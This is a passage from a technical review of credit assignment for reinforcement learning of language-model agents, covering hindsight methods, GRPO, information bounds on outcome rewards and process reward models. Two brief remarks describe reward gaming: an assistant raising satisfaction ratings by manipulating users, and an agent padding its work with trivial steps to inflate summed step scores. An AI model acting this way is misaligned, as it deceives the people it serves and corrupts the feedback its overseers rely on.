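*RUDDER* (2018) replaces the late reward with a series of earlier ones. It trains a network with memory to predict the return from the steps so far, and gives each step a new reward equal to the change in the prediction:

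new reward at step t = predicted return after t steps − predicted return after t − 1 steps

This resembles temporal-difference learning without discounting, except that the network learns directly from final returns, so the information doesn't have to travel back one step at a time. The network also takes the whole history as input, so it can connect a success with a key the agent picked up 100 steps earlier. If its final prediction is correct, the new rewards add up to the old return minus a starting amount that no action affects, so the best action rule stays the same.

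In one comparison, RUDDER's advantage grew with the delay. Learning from whole returns took about three times as long as RUDDER at a delay of 10 and about 19 times as long at a delay of 50, though its results varied enormously between trials. Q-learning took 19 times as long as RUDDER at a delay of 10 and 100 times as long at a delay of 35.

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes later versions that simplify the idea. One fits a reward to each combination of situation and action so that the rewards in a trajectory add up to its return. Another divides the return equally among the steps, an option that Minsky considered. Equal shares can be informative after many trajectories, because an action that appears mostly in high-return trajectories gets a higher average share.

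None of this settles how to divide credit among actions that jointly cause an outcome. Suppose the library's whole winter is one trajectory and the clock failure counts as a loss of 1. A failure predictor would barely raise its estimate after the November patch, which was harmless on its own, but would raise it sharply after the December patch. The December patch would therefore get almost all the blame. If the agent had merged the patches in the opposite order, the other patch would have been blamed instead.

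The *Shapley value*, from game theory, removes the effect of order by averaging each action's contribution over all possible orders. Each patch would then get −0.5. The calculation requires the result of every combination of actions. There are 2ⁿ combinations for n actions, or about 10⁶⁰ for a month at the library. Zhang describes a method for language models that estimates the values from a sample of combinations.

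### Working backwards from the outcome

Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed *hindsight credit assignment* in 2019. It asks how much more probable an action becomes once the outcome is known. Let h(a | s, G) be the probability that the agent took action a in situation s, given that the return turned out to be G. Then

Q(s, a) = average over trajectories from s of [h(a | s, G) / π(a | s)] × G

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent uses a quick check in half its attempts and a thorough check in the other half, and 40 per cent of all attempts succeed. If 75 per cent of the successes used the thorough check, the ratio for that check is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and its success rate is 1.5 × 0.4, or 60 per cent. The ratio for the quick check is 0.5, so its success rate is 20 per cent. If a step has no effect on the outcome, knowing the outcome doesn't change the action probabilities, so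 the ratio is 1 for every action and none gets an advantage. Each outcome also provides evidence about the actions that the agent didn't take.

The original version could condition on a later situation instead of the return, but a later situation can reveal which action the agent took. For example, if the agent is still carrying an umbrella in the afternoon, it must have taken the umbrella in the morning. The ratio is then zero for every action except the one taken, and the method is no less noisy than REINFORCE. COCOA, a 2023 method, conditions on later rewards instead.

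Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, used a 50-step version of the umbrella problem to show a remaining weakness in COCOA. Only the first action matters, and it changes the last reward by 0.04. Every step before the last gives a random reward of −0.08 or +0.12, so the total varies by about 0.7 regardless of the action. A learner that credits each action with the whole return would need about 1,200 trajectories in each of the two starting situations before averaging reduced the noise to the size of the effect. COCOA learned slowly here even with perfect hindsight probabilities, because it still treated the reward immediately after an action as REINFORCE does. Ramesh and colleagues applied the hindsight ratio to that reward as well. In a separate test with a single decision, this change reduced the variance of the updates from 5.99 to 0.11.

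The agent has to learn the hindsight probabilities, which change whenever its action rule changes. Ramesh and colleagues found that an ordinary critic is the better choice when useful feedback follows soon after an action.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, needs neither a critic nor hindsight probabilities. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets

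credit = (its return − the group's average return) / the group's standard deviation

With two successes in eight attempts, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433 (dividing by eight, not seven). Every token in a successful attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and every token in a failed one gets about −0.58, even if it belongs to a good step.

Other attempts can correct this. An action that occurs in all eight attempts gets a total credit of 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero. If a good action occurs in both successes and three of the failures, its total is still positive. But with only eight attempts, a good action can be penalised by chance. Suppose a better opening raises the chance of success from 20 to 40 per cent, and four of the eight attempts use it. All four of those attempts will fail in 13 per cent of such groups. If any of the other attempts then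 succeeds, training makes the better opening less likely. If all eight fail, every credit is zero and the agent learns nothing.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that GRPO also uses one baseline for the whole attempt. In the failed repair, the agent's chance of success rose to 0.70 and then dropped to 0.20, but GRPO would have compared the result with the same group average at every step. GRPO's main attraction is that it saves memory by doing without a critic, which for a large language model can need about as much memory as the model itself.

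Zhang gives typical lengths for common benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Rounds of action and response | Tokens per attempt | Points where a decision matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1 | 200–800 | 3–10 steps |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 1 | 10,000 to over 30,000 | 20–100 steps |
| ALFWorld and WebShop | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 | 5–20 rounds |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 20 to over 100 | 100,000 to over 500,000 | 20 to over 100 rounds |
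| OSWorld (using a desktop computer) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 | 50–100 rounds |

In one set of experiments that Zhang reviews, agents trained on a single final reward began repeating safe actions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) finds the same concern throughout a much larger literature on long tasks, where researchers keep adding feedback on single steps because final results become less informative. Zhang counts 56 methods for assigning credit in language models between January 2024 and July 2026. Researchers have mostly tested them on 5 to 30 rounds, well short of the longest tasks in the table.

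### Three approaches from 2026

Several recent methods keep GRPO's comparison of whole attempts but also credit each step separately. After a successful attempt, Tan and colleagues insert the final result into the model's prompt, calculate the probability the model now assigns to each action it took, and give more credit to the more probable actions. With a 7-billion-parameter model, their method succeeded on 91.4 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 77.6 per cent for GRPO, and on 73.8 per cent of WebShop tasks, compared with 66.1 per cent.

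Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) point out in *RELACE*, however, that the calculation departs from the theory. The hindsight ratio should compare an action's probability with and without knowledge of the result, but Tan and colleagues divide each action's hindsight score by the average score of all the actions in the attempt. Suppose an attempt has a routine action, whose probability is 0.9 with or without knowledge of the result, and a crucial one, whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 when the result is known. The correct ratios are 1 and 5. Dividing by the average of 0.7 gives 1.3 and 0.7, so the routine action gets more credit than the crucial one.

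Chakrabarti and Indurthi calculate both probabilities and then compare the weighted returns of actions taken from the same observed situation, but they describe their weights as a measure of relevance, not of what the action caused. Because the weights multiply the return, every action in a failed attempt with zero return has a weighted return of zero, and only the comparison with other attempts can distinguish between those actions.

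*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for the step. The step credit comes from an earlier method, GiGPO, which finds moments in different attempts where the agent saw exactly the same thing and compares the returns that followed. The mixture is

credit = (1 − w) × attempt credit + w × step credit

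The weight w is at least 0.5, and it is higher when the agent's response was less probable relative to its other responses in the same attempt. An improbable response suggests that the agent had real alternatives, so the choice is more likely to have affected the outcome.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, this method reached a success rate of 96.88 per cent, compared with 93.05 for the best fixed mixture, 85.94 for attempt credit alone and 84.60 for step credit alone. Shuffling the weights among the steps of each attempt lowered success to 88.54 per cent, which suggests that it matters which steps get the higher weights. But the advantage over the best fixed mixture is about five of the 128 test tasks. The main result for each model size also comes from a single trained model, and the experimenters picked the saved version that scored best in validation.

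Liu and colleagues keep the critic and try to improve it by having it predict the probability that the task will eventually succeed, as well as the return. Changes in that probability provide extra credit, as in the failed repair. The method measures the accuracy of the success predictions on the current batch and reduces their influence when they are poor. If success is the only reward and there is no discounting, both predictions have the same target, so any gain must come from how the critic learns.

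The next table gives success rates in per cent for 1.5-billion-parameter models, beside the strongest competing method in each publication.

| Source | ALFWorld | Strongest competitor | WebShop | Strongest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 93.4 | 91.4 | 78.1 | 76.6 |
| *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* | 96.9 | 94.9 | 81.0 | 78.1 |
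| Chakrabarti and Indurthi | 96.4 | 92.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

GRPO scores 72.8 on ALFWorld and 56.8 on WebShop in the first two of these comparisons. Finer credit therefore seems to add about 20 percentage points on these tasks, while the newest methods differ from their closest competitors by only one to four points. Gains that small are hard to trust because GiGPO's score on ALFWorld ranges from 86.1 to 93.3 across the three publications, depending on the set-up, and two of the three took their competitors' scores from earlier papers. In addition, only 10 of the 42 papers that Zhang audited in detail reported results from repeated training runs.

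None of the models trained with these methods has more than 8 billion parameters, and attempts are limited to 50 steps on ALFWorld and usually 15 on WebShop. The gains may not carry over to larger models or to tasks that take hundreds of steps. Training on these particular tasks also makes a large difference. In Chakrabarti and Indurthi's comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading commercial model without such training, scores 86.0 on ALFWorld but only 25.3 on WebShop.

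### When credit measures cause and effect

A method can improve training without measuring an action's effect. To measure that effect, one can restore the exact situation before the action, try an alternative, and run both versions to the end. Zhang proves that the average difference in return is then an unbiased estimate of the action's effect. Both versions must continue under the same action rule, scoring and treatment of chance events. The measured effect also depends on the alternative, since merging a patch may be better than rejecting it but worse than asking for a correction.

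Restoring the situation is hard. Giving a language model the same text again doesn't necessarily restore its internal state, and it doesn't restore a database that the agent has changed. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical runs to see how much they differ by chance. Comparing actions also takes many runs. Distinguishing a 60 per cent chance of success from a 50 per cent chance takes nearly 800 by the standard calculation, so testing one alternative at each round of a 64-round software repair would take about 50,000. Resetting the environment can take seconds or minutes each time.

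Without restoration, the log may be as uninformative as that of the maintainer with the private correspondence. Zhang's formal version of that case is very short. A hidden fair coin determines the action, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The text before the action is always the same, and the reward is always 1. Two different worlds would produce this log:

| | Reward for action 1 | Reward for action 0 | Reward in the log |
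|---|---|---|---|
| World A, heads | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| World A, tails | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| World B, heads | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| World B, tails | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Choosing action 1 instead of action 0 raises the average reward by 0.5 in world A and lowers it by 0.5 in world B. Applied to this log, the usual methods would all estimate no effect. The estimated value is 1 before and after the action, so temporal-difference learning gives zero credit. GRPO also gives zero credit, because the rewards within the group are all the same. The hindsight ratio is 1 for both actions, because knowing that the reward was 1 doesn't change the probability that either action was taken.

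An agent that learns from its own attempts can better judge what its actions cause. It picks each action at random, with probabilities that depend only on its input, so no hidden factor can influence both the choice and the outcome. Its trials are in effect small randomised experiments, provided that the record contains the whole input and the agent sometimes tries each action.

Suppose the project can restore the library to its state before either patch was merged and run simulated servers through to April. The clocks are right if it rejects only the November patch, and also if it rejects only the December patch. Each merge therefore has an effect of −1. Effects, unlike shares of blame, don't have to add up to the outcome. Here they sum to −2 although only one failure occurred, because rejecting either patch would have prevented it.

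## How much can be learned from the final result alone?

A training method can't get more information out of a result than the result contains, however it divides the credit. *Outcome supervision* means training only on a judgement of the final result, and *process supervision* means training on judgements of the separate steps. Outcome supervision takes less work because nobody has to judge the steps, but a trajectory of 200 decisions may yield only a single pass or fail.

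### At most one bit per attempt

A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one answer is more likely, the learner could have guessed it, so hearing it is worth less on average. For an agent with success rate p, the average information in a pass or fail (its *entropy*) is

bits per attempt = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

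Learning only whether an attempt succeeded or failed gives an average of exactly 1 bit of information when the success rate is 50 per cent. At 1 per cent, a success gives log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, but 99 of every 100 attempts fail and each failure gives only 0.014 bits, so the average is 0.08 bits. The average is the same at 99 per cent, where the rare failures give 6.6 bits each.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Groups of eight attempts with identical results |
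|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 92% |
| One in a million | 0.00002 | over 99.99% |

The last column matters for GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same result.

*Pretraining*, in which a language model learns to predict each next token of existing text, offers far more information than a mark for the final answer. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 can store about 3 bits per token of its training text. DeepSeek-R1's answers to competition problems average 23,000 tokens. If a model could learn 3 bits from every token, a text of that length would supply about 70,000 bits, while a mark for the final answer supplies at most one.

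*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, does this calculation for a whole training run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sister model of DeepSeek-R1, was trained for 10,400 rounds, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. The rewards for those 5.3 million attempts contained at most 5.3 million bits, or two-thirds of a megabyte.

Under the bound, a learner with n pass-or-fail results can tell apart at most 2ⁿ action rules, so 20 results can't single out the best of more than about a million. Learning often takes many more attempts than this minimum. Identifying the better of the library's two checks requires only one bit of information, but it took about 400 trials, with each result carrying about 0.6 bits, because chance also affects which patches fail.

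But learning can still be fast if the agent has little left to learn. The bound also leaves out what the agent observes during the attempt. An error message can show why a command failed, regardless of the final result. But a method that trains only on the reward doesn't use the message directly.

### Working out the steps from the totals

A learner that sees only the total reward for each trajectory may need more trajectories than one that sees the reward for every step. Published results on the size of this increase range from small to exponential, depending largely on what the data cover.

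*Coverage* describes how well the data represent what a new rule would do. If a task has 20 stages with two options at each, and the logged agent chose by tossing a coin, each option at a given stage appears in half of the trajectories on average. A rule that always picks that option does so twice as often as the logged agent did, so the coefficient of *state-action coverage* is 2 (lower is better). But any given sequence of 20 options appears on average in only one of 2²⁰ trajectories, so the coefficient of *trajectory coverage* is about a million. Importance weighting depends on trajectory coverage, because here it discards every trajectory that departs from the new rule at any stage.

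Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that learning from totals requires only state-action coverage. Their method takes half of the log and fits a reward to each combination of situation and action, so that the rewards in each trajectory add up as nearly as possible to the recorded total. It then attaches these rewards to the steps in the other half and passes the result to any algorithm that expects a reward at every step. If the return lies between 0 and 1, the fitted rewards misjudge the return of a new rule by at most about

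√(H³ × C / n)

where C is the state-action coefficient and n is the number of trajectories. (The formula leaves out constants and a term that grows slowly with the number of candidate reward functions, one of which has to be correct.) To keep this error below ε, the learner needs about H³ × C/ε² trajectories. Outcome supervision is therefore no harder than process supervision, apart from factors that grow as a power of H.

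The result is surprising because a fitted reward that is too high at one step and too low at another can still give the right total. Suppose the log contains two ways of reaching a midpoint, W and X, each followed by the same continuation, Y. If the fitted totals are right for both trajectories, the errors for W and X must be equal, because each cancels the error for Y. The fitted rewards therefore still rank W and X correctly. Jia and colleagues extended this reasoning to long trajectories that pass through common situations.

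When each token counts as an action, a language model's state is the whole text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that state-action coverage then becomes essentially as demanding as trajectory coverage. Process supervision, which judges every step, doesn't remove this problem, because its guarantees depend on the same coverage coefficient.

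An agent that makes its own attempts can improve its coverage as it learns. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) measures the best achievable coverage by *coverability*, the state-action coefficient under the best mix of data an agent could collect. Coverability is a property of the task and equals 2 in the 20-stage example. The paper's algorithm needs about H³/ε² trajectories, multiplied by the coverability and by a measure of the complexity of the candidate reward and value functions.

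In each round, the algorithm looks for a combination of rewards and values that fits the results so far and predicts a high return, and derives a new action rule from it. It then tries the rule for one step, for two steps and so on up to H, each time finishing the trajectory with a fixed reference rule. The rewards and values have to be estimated together because, in the worst case, an agent that fits the rewards first keeps returning to situations where it learns nothing new and never finds a good rule. The algorithm saves trajectories but requires heavy computation. A simpler version works where actions have predictable effects.

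Chen and colleagues also constructed a two-step problem in which the rewards depend on d features of the situation and action. Known algorithms need about d²/ε² trajectories if they see the reward at each step. Under outcome supervision, where only the total is visible, the number of trajectories any algorithm needs grows exponentially with d.

A simplified version shows how much information can be lost when an agent sees only the total reward. An agent sets 20 switches at once. The reward at step one rises with every correct switch, and the reward at step two falls by the same amount unless all 20 are correct. If the agent sees both rewards, it can change one switch at a time and find the right setting in about 20 attempts. If it sees only the total, it gets the same number for all but one of about a million settings.

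This fits with the favourable results because no mix of data covers a million settings well, so the coverability coefficient is enormous too. With separate rewards, the agent doesn't need coverage because it can learn about untried settings from those it has tried, but adding the rewards together destroys the pattern that makes this possible.

### What a longer horizon costs

Even with good coverage, a number of trajectories that grows as a "power of H" can be large. Ren and Xie (2026) found the exact power for learning from a log in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*. If each step contributes between 0 and 1, so that the return lies between 0 and H, a learner needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories to get within ε of the best return. They proved that no method can do better in general.

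The hardest case considered is a simple chain with two actions at each step, where the agent's choices affect its rewards but not the situations it meets. A rough calculation shows where the fourth power comes from. Suppose the recorded outcome is either 0 or H, with an average equal to the sum of the step rewards. The noise is then proportional to H, so the difference between two actions can be estimated from n trajectories to within about H/√n. Mistakes of that size at each of the H steps add up to H²/√n, which falls to ε when n = H⁴/ε².

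The practical cost depends on how the user measures error. The table leaves out constants, so only the ratios are meaningful.

| Horizon | To get within 1 point of the best return | To get within 5% of the maximum return |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 200 | 1.6 billion | 16 million |

Making the horizon ten times longer requires 10,000 times as much data to keep the absolute error fixed, but 100 times as much to keep the error at a fixed fraction of the maximum return. The date library's maintainers should use the first figure if every failure harms somebody, because the number of failures then matters, and the second if they only want to keep the failure rate low.

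When error is measured as a fraction of the maximum return, the requirement is H²/ε², which is lower than the H³/ε² of the two earlier guarantees but depends on a stronger assumption. Ren and Xie assume that no step contributes more than 1/H of the maximum, while the earlier guarantees allow a single step to determine the whole return.

Ren and Xie conclude that replacing step rewards with a total increases the number of trajectories needed by a factor of H, because the corresponding figure for per-step rewards is H³/ε². That figure is a lower bound, which Xie and colleagues proved in 2021. It shows that learners with per-step rewards may need that many trajectories, so establishing the gap also requires a method that needs no more than that under the same conditions. The figure also doesn't describe Ren and Xie's chain. If each step's reward there has noise of at most about 1, the rough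 calculation gives H²/ε² for per-step rewards, so using the total would increase the number of trajectories by a factor of H².

Noise is the main reason so many trajectories are needed. If the recorded outcome were the exact sum of fixed step rewards, 21 well-chosen trajectories would be enough for a 20-step chain. The learner could use them to solve exactly for the 21 unknowns, which are the total reward for one reference trajectory and the difference in reward between the two actions at each step.

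A learner may not even need a score. Ren and Xie showed that comparisons, in which a judge says which of two trajectories is better, give the same dependence on H up to constants. Jia and colleagues point out that, in the standard model of such judgements, these constants grow exponentially with the range of possible returns. When one trajectory is so much better that the judge always prefers it, the learner can no longer tell from the comparison how much better it is.

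### When every stage has to succeed

Now let the 20-stage task succeed only if the agent picks the right option at every stage. State-action coverage is as good as before, with a coefficient of 2. But an agent that tosses coins succeeds once in 1,048,576 attempts, and each failure rules out only one sequence. Ren and Xie proved that, for some tasks of this form, a learner's expected shortfall from the best rule is at least

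¼ × (1 − n × 2^(1−H))

To bring the shortfall below 1/8, the learner needs more than 2^(H−2) trajectories, where H is the number of stages. For 20 stages that bound is 262,144, and a log of that size has only a 22 per cent chance of containing a success. For 30 stages the bound is about 268 million.

Every result is exact this time, so noise isn't the cause. Letting the agent choose its own attempts wouldn't help much, because trying the sequences one by one takes about 524,000 attempts on average. With feedback on each stage, a single attempt would be enough, because it would show which choices were wrong, and at those stages the other option must be right.

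Ren and Xie give mathematical reasoning as an example of this form, because methods that score each step of a solution effectively require every step to be correct. But few real tasks are as strict as the theorem's. A proof usually has more than one valid next line, and a programmer who makes a bad edit can read the error message and undo it. The theorem applies most directly to tasks with irreversible steps and little choice of method, such as landing a spacecraft or moving a live database without a backup.

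Sometimes the designer's scoring rule determines whether the outcome is all-or-nothing or a sum. The library's maintainers could count a month as a success only if none of its 200 patches causes a failure. If each patch had a 99 per cent chance of being sound, 13 per cent of months would succeed. At 95 per cent, only about one month in 28,500 would succeed, and the agent would have almost nothing to learn from. If the maintainers count the failures instead, the outcome is a sum and the milder bounds apply. Partial credit can mislead, though, because a program that passes 49 of its 50 tests may still be useless.

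### Why training on final answers worked

DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason over thousands of tokens from rewards that depended on its final answers. The last theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes data from an agent that doesn't know which option is right. If the agent already picks the right option 90 per cent of the time at each of the 20 stages, 12 per cent of its attempts succeed. It can then expect its first success after about eight attempts instead of a million, and that success reveals the whole sequence.

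A modest improvement at each stage then makes a large difference to success on the whole task. If training raises the agent's reliability from 90 to 99 per cent per stage, its success rate rises from 12 to 82 per cent. Someone who saw only the final results might think the agent had learned something new, although it could already do every stage.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* how little a pretrained model may have left to learn. They froze a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes, or 208 bits), which controlled small changes throughout the network. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. After training on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the model got 91 per cent right.

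The size of that gain is uncertain, because Morris and colleagues give the starting score as 76 per cent in their text and 88.2 per cent in a table. The improvement is clearer in their harder tests, where training 13 numbers on harder problems raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent. Earlier researchers had reached 55.2 per cent by training all 7.6 billion of the model's numbers, so the 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the improvement from full training. Those 13 numbers hold only 208 bits, too few to contain a mathematics course, so the model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed.

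Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and that Llama models needed larger updates to do as well. Researchers at Thinking Machines used a Llama model for some of their experiments because of Qwen's possible exposure. They froze the original network and trained an add-on with 3 million parameters, which learned mathematics from final answers just as well as the model did when all 8 billion parameters were trained. On one dataset, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplied at most 320,000 bits, well within the add-on's capacity.

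A model can learn a lot from a few bits of feedback if they concern what matters for the answer. When Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions, the model scored 83 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 91 per cent when it learned from rewards. A worked solution contains more information than a reward, but it doesn't mark which words matter for the answer. Training such a small update to reproduce every word leaves little capacity for the ones that matter. When the model learns from rewards on several attempts, whatever helps tends to appear in the successful ones, while incidental wording appears in successful and failed attempts alike, so its effect averages out. The comparison may understate how well imitation can work, because the model didn't write the solutions it imitated, and training on its own successful attempts could give a different result.

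*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative commentary with no new data, takes this argument further. It argues that rewards can move a model only a short distance, though in a precise direction, so the method works only if a good action rule is already close by. On this view, learning a language from pass-or-fail results would require far too many bits, and earlier game-playing programs needed so much practice because they started from nothing.

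On longer tasks, such as ALFWorld's household tasks, agents trained with GRPO still learned from final results alone, but assigning finer-grained credit to their actions worked much better.

The starting success rate also becomes harder to achieve. Suppose a software repair takes 64 rounds and one bad round makes it fail. An agent that gets 90 per cent of rounds right succeeds about once in 850 attempts, and 99 per cent of its groups of eight attempts contain no successes. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* gives this as the reason for the growing importance of *mid-training*, in which developers continue training a model by prediction on text that resembles the target task. If mid-training raised the agent's reliability to 97 per cent per round, one attempt in seven would succeed, and most groups of eight would contain both successes and failures.

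## Does judging the steps solve the problem?

Judging each round of a 64-round software repair as good or bad would give the agent up to 64 bits of feedback instead of one, and would show where the attempt went wrong. Process supervision provides these judgments, usually through a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution. The scores can be used to choose the best of several finished attempts or as rewards in training.

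### Where the judgements come from

The most direct way to get step labels is to have people read each solution line by line and mark the mistakes. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes these labels as high-quality but slow and expensive to collect, especially when the labeller must be an expert.

*Rollouts* score a step by repeated trials instead of a reader's judgment. The trainer stops a solution after the step, has a model finish it several times, and records the share of finishes that reach the right answer. If six of eight finishes succeed, the step scores 0.75. The score depends on the finishing model, since a strong model may recover from a bad step and a weak one may fail after a good step. Eight finishes from each of 64 rounds would also take 512 runs.

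*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the number of tests with a divide-and-conquer search. The search tests the middle of a solution, then repeats this on the half that must contain the first mistake, so it can find that mistake among 16 steps with four tests. This produced more than 1.5 million step labels without human help. A reward model trained on those labels, combined with a weighted vote among several answers, raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini Pro from 51 to 69.4 per cent on 500 competition problems.

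The third source is a language model that judges each step. Some of these judges write out their reasons before giving a verdict, as *PRO-Step* (2026) explains. *PRO-Step* also points out that most research on process reward models concerns formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is right. When an agent looks up information as it works, the judge also has to check whether the documents the agent found support what it wrote.

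Whatever their source, the step scores must be combined into one score for the whole solution. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies the probabilities that each step is correct, which penalizes longer solutions. If every step has a probability of 0.95, a five-step solution scores 0.77, and the same solution written out in 20 steps scores 0.36. Adding the scores favors longer solutions, because an agent can raise its total by padding its work with trivial steps.

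### Two early experiments

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision for a language model. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. For process supervision, they trained the model to imitate worked solutions written by people. For outcome supervision, the model wrote its own solutions, and they trained it on those that reached the right answer.

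They also trained two reward models to choose among 96 attempts at each problem. One learned from final answers, and the other learned from people who marked the first major mistake in a solution. A major mistake is a step that is wrong or that has to be undone before the solution can succeed. The labels covered 1,560 solutions and 9,856 steps. The table gives error rates in per cent. The last column shows how often solutions with a correct final answer still contained a wrong step.

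| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong answers | Faulty solutions among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Worked solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Worked solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6 | 12.4 |

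Training on final answers produced correct answers almost as often, and needed only a few tokens of human input per problem instead of hundreds. But it led to more faulty solutions. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly answered 12, after writing that "there are 2 days in a day". The rates of faulty solutions are rough because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8 per cent would be 7.9 per cent if both annotators had to find a mistake, and 31.7 per cent if one was enough.

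The third and fourth rows are surprisingly close. The reward model trained on final answers had learned to recognise good steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that checking a step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They also warn that mathematics may be a special case, since wrong steps there rarely lead to the right answer. In other tasks, a bad step can improve the measured result. For example, an assistant may get higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

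*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder competition problems and far more labels. People marked 800,000 steps as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, mostly in convincing solutions with wrong answers. A reward model trained on these labels picked out correct solutions to 78 per cent of the test problems, and the researchers concluded that process supervision significantly outperforms outcome supervision.

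That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, the outcome-trained reward model in the large-scale comparison learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, so the two models differed in their training examples as well as their labels. Second, the model that wrote the solutions stayed fixed, so the experiment showed that step labels produce a better judge of finished work but left open whether an agent trained on that judge's scores would improve. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), also claimed a safety benefit, because process supervision trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned that a model's written steps need not match the computation that produces its answer.

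Later tests found weaknesses in these judges. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that Zheng and colleagues found process reward models usually fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and in MATH, the collection Lightman's team used. General language models prompted to criticise each step did better. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks biology laboratory protocols, cites that test and a second one as evidence that trained step judges have limits.

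### Correct steps and useful steps

A step can be correct without helping. An agent looking for the clock fault in the date library might summarise the library's documentation accurately and be no closer to finding the fault. It might also guess wrongly that the fault is in the code that reads dates, run a test that rules this out, and so narrow the search. A judge of correctness would prefer the summary, although the wrong guess did more to help the agent find the fault.

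Labelling rules often mix the two standards. In *VersaPRM* (2025), a good step must be accurate and easy to verify, but it may lead in the wrong direction as long as the approach is logical. Accurate steps that add little get a middle grade. For agents, correctness may not be well defined. Opening one file before another is neither true nor false, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the merit of such an action has to be estimated from eventual outcomes.

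Rollouts estimate the chance of success after a step, but a high chance doesn't mean the step helped. If success was 95 per cent likely before a step and 90 per cent likely after it, the step did harm but still scores 0.90. The change in the chance of success, here −0.05, is the better measure. This change is called the action's advantage under the rule that carries out the rollouts.

Jia and colleagues proved that the advantage under any reference rule can serve as a process reward without changing which action rule is best. The argument is short. If V stands for the values under the reference rule, an action's advantage is the average of the temporal-difference credit

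r + V(s′) − V(s)

As before, the intermediate values cancel along a trajectory, which leaves the return minus the value of the starting point. The expected total of the advantages is therefore

return of the new rule − return of the reference rule

The second term is the same for every new rule, so the rule that collects the most advantage also has the highest return, even if the reference rule is poor.

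The same doesn't hold for Q, the expected return after an action, which the success rate of rollouts measures. Jia and colleagues give a two-step example in which the agent first goes left or right and then chooses again. Only the second choice earns a reward, which is 1 or 0 on the left and 2/3 or 1/2 on the right. The reference rule goes left and always makes the worse second choice. The table assumes the new rule makes the better second choice.

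| First move | Actual return | Sum of Q | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent trained to maximise the sum of Q goes right and loses a third of the available return. The sum counts the same expected reward twice, as a forecast at the first step and as a reward at the second. Using rollout success rates to choose among finished solutions is less risky because it doesn't require adding them up.

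The theorem guarantees the right result eventually, but not quickly. In the task with 20 stages, all of which have to succeed, a reference rule that tosses a coin at each stage has a one in 1,048,576 chance of success. A correct first choice raises that to one in 524,288, a change that no practical number of rollouts would detect. If the reference rule is right 90 per cent of the time, the chance of success is 13.5 per cent after a correct first choice and zero after a wrong one. Sixteen rollouts from the correct choice would include at least one success nine times out of ten.

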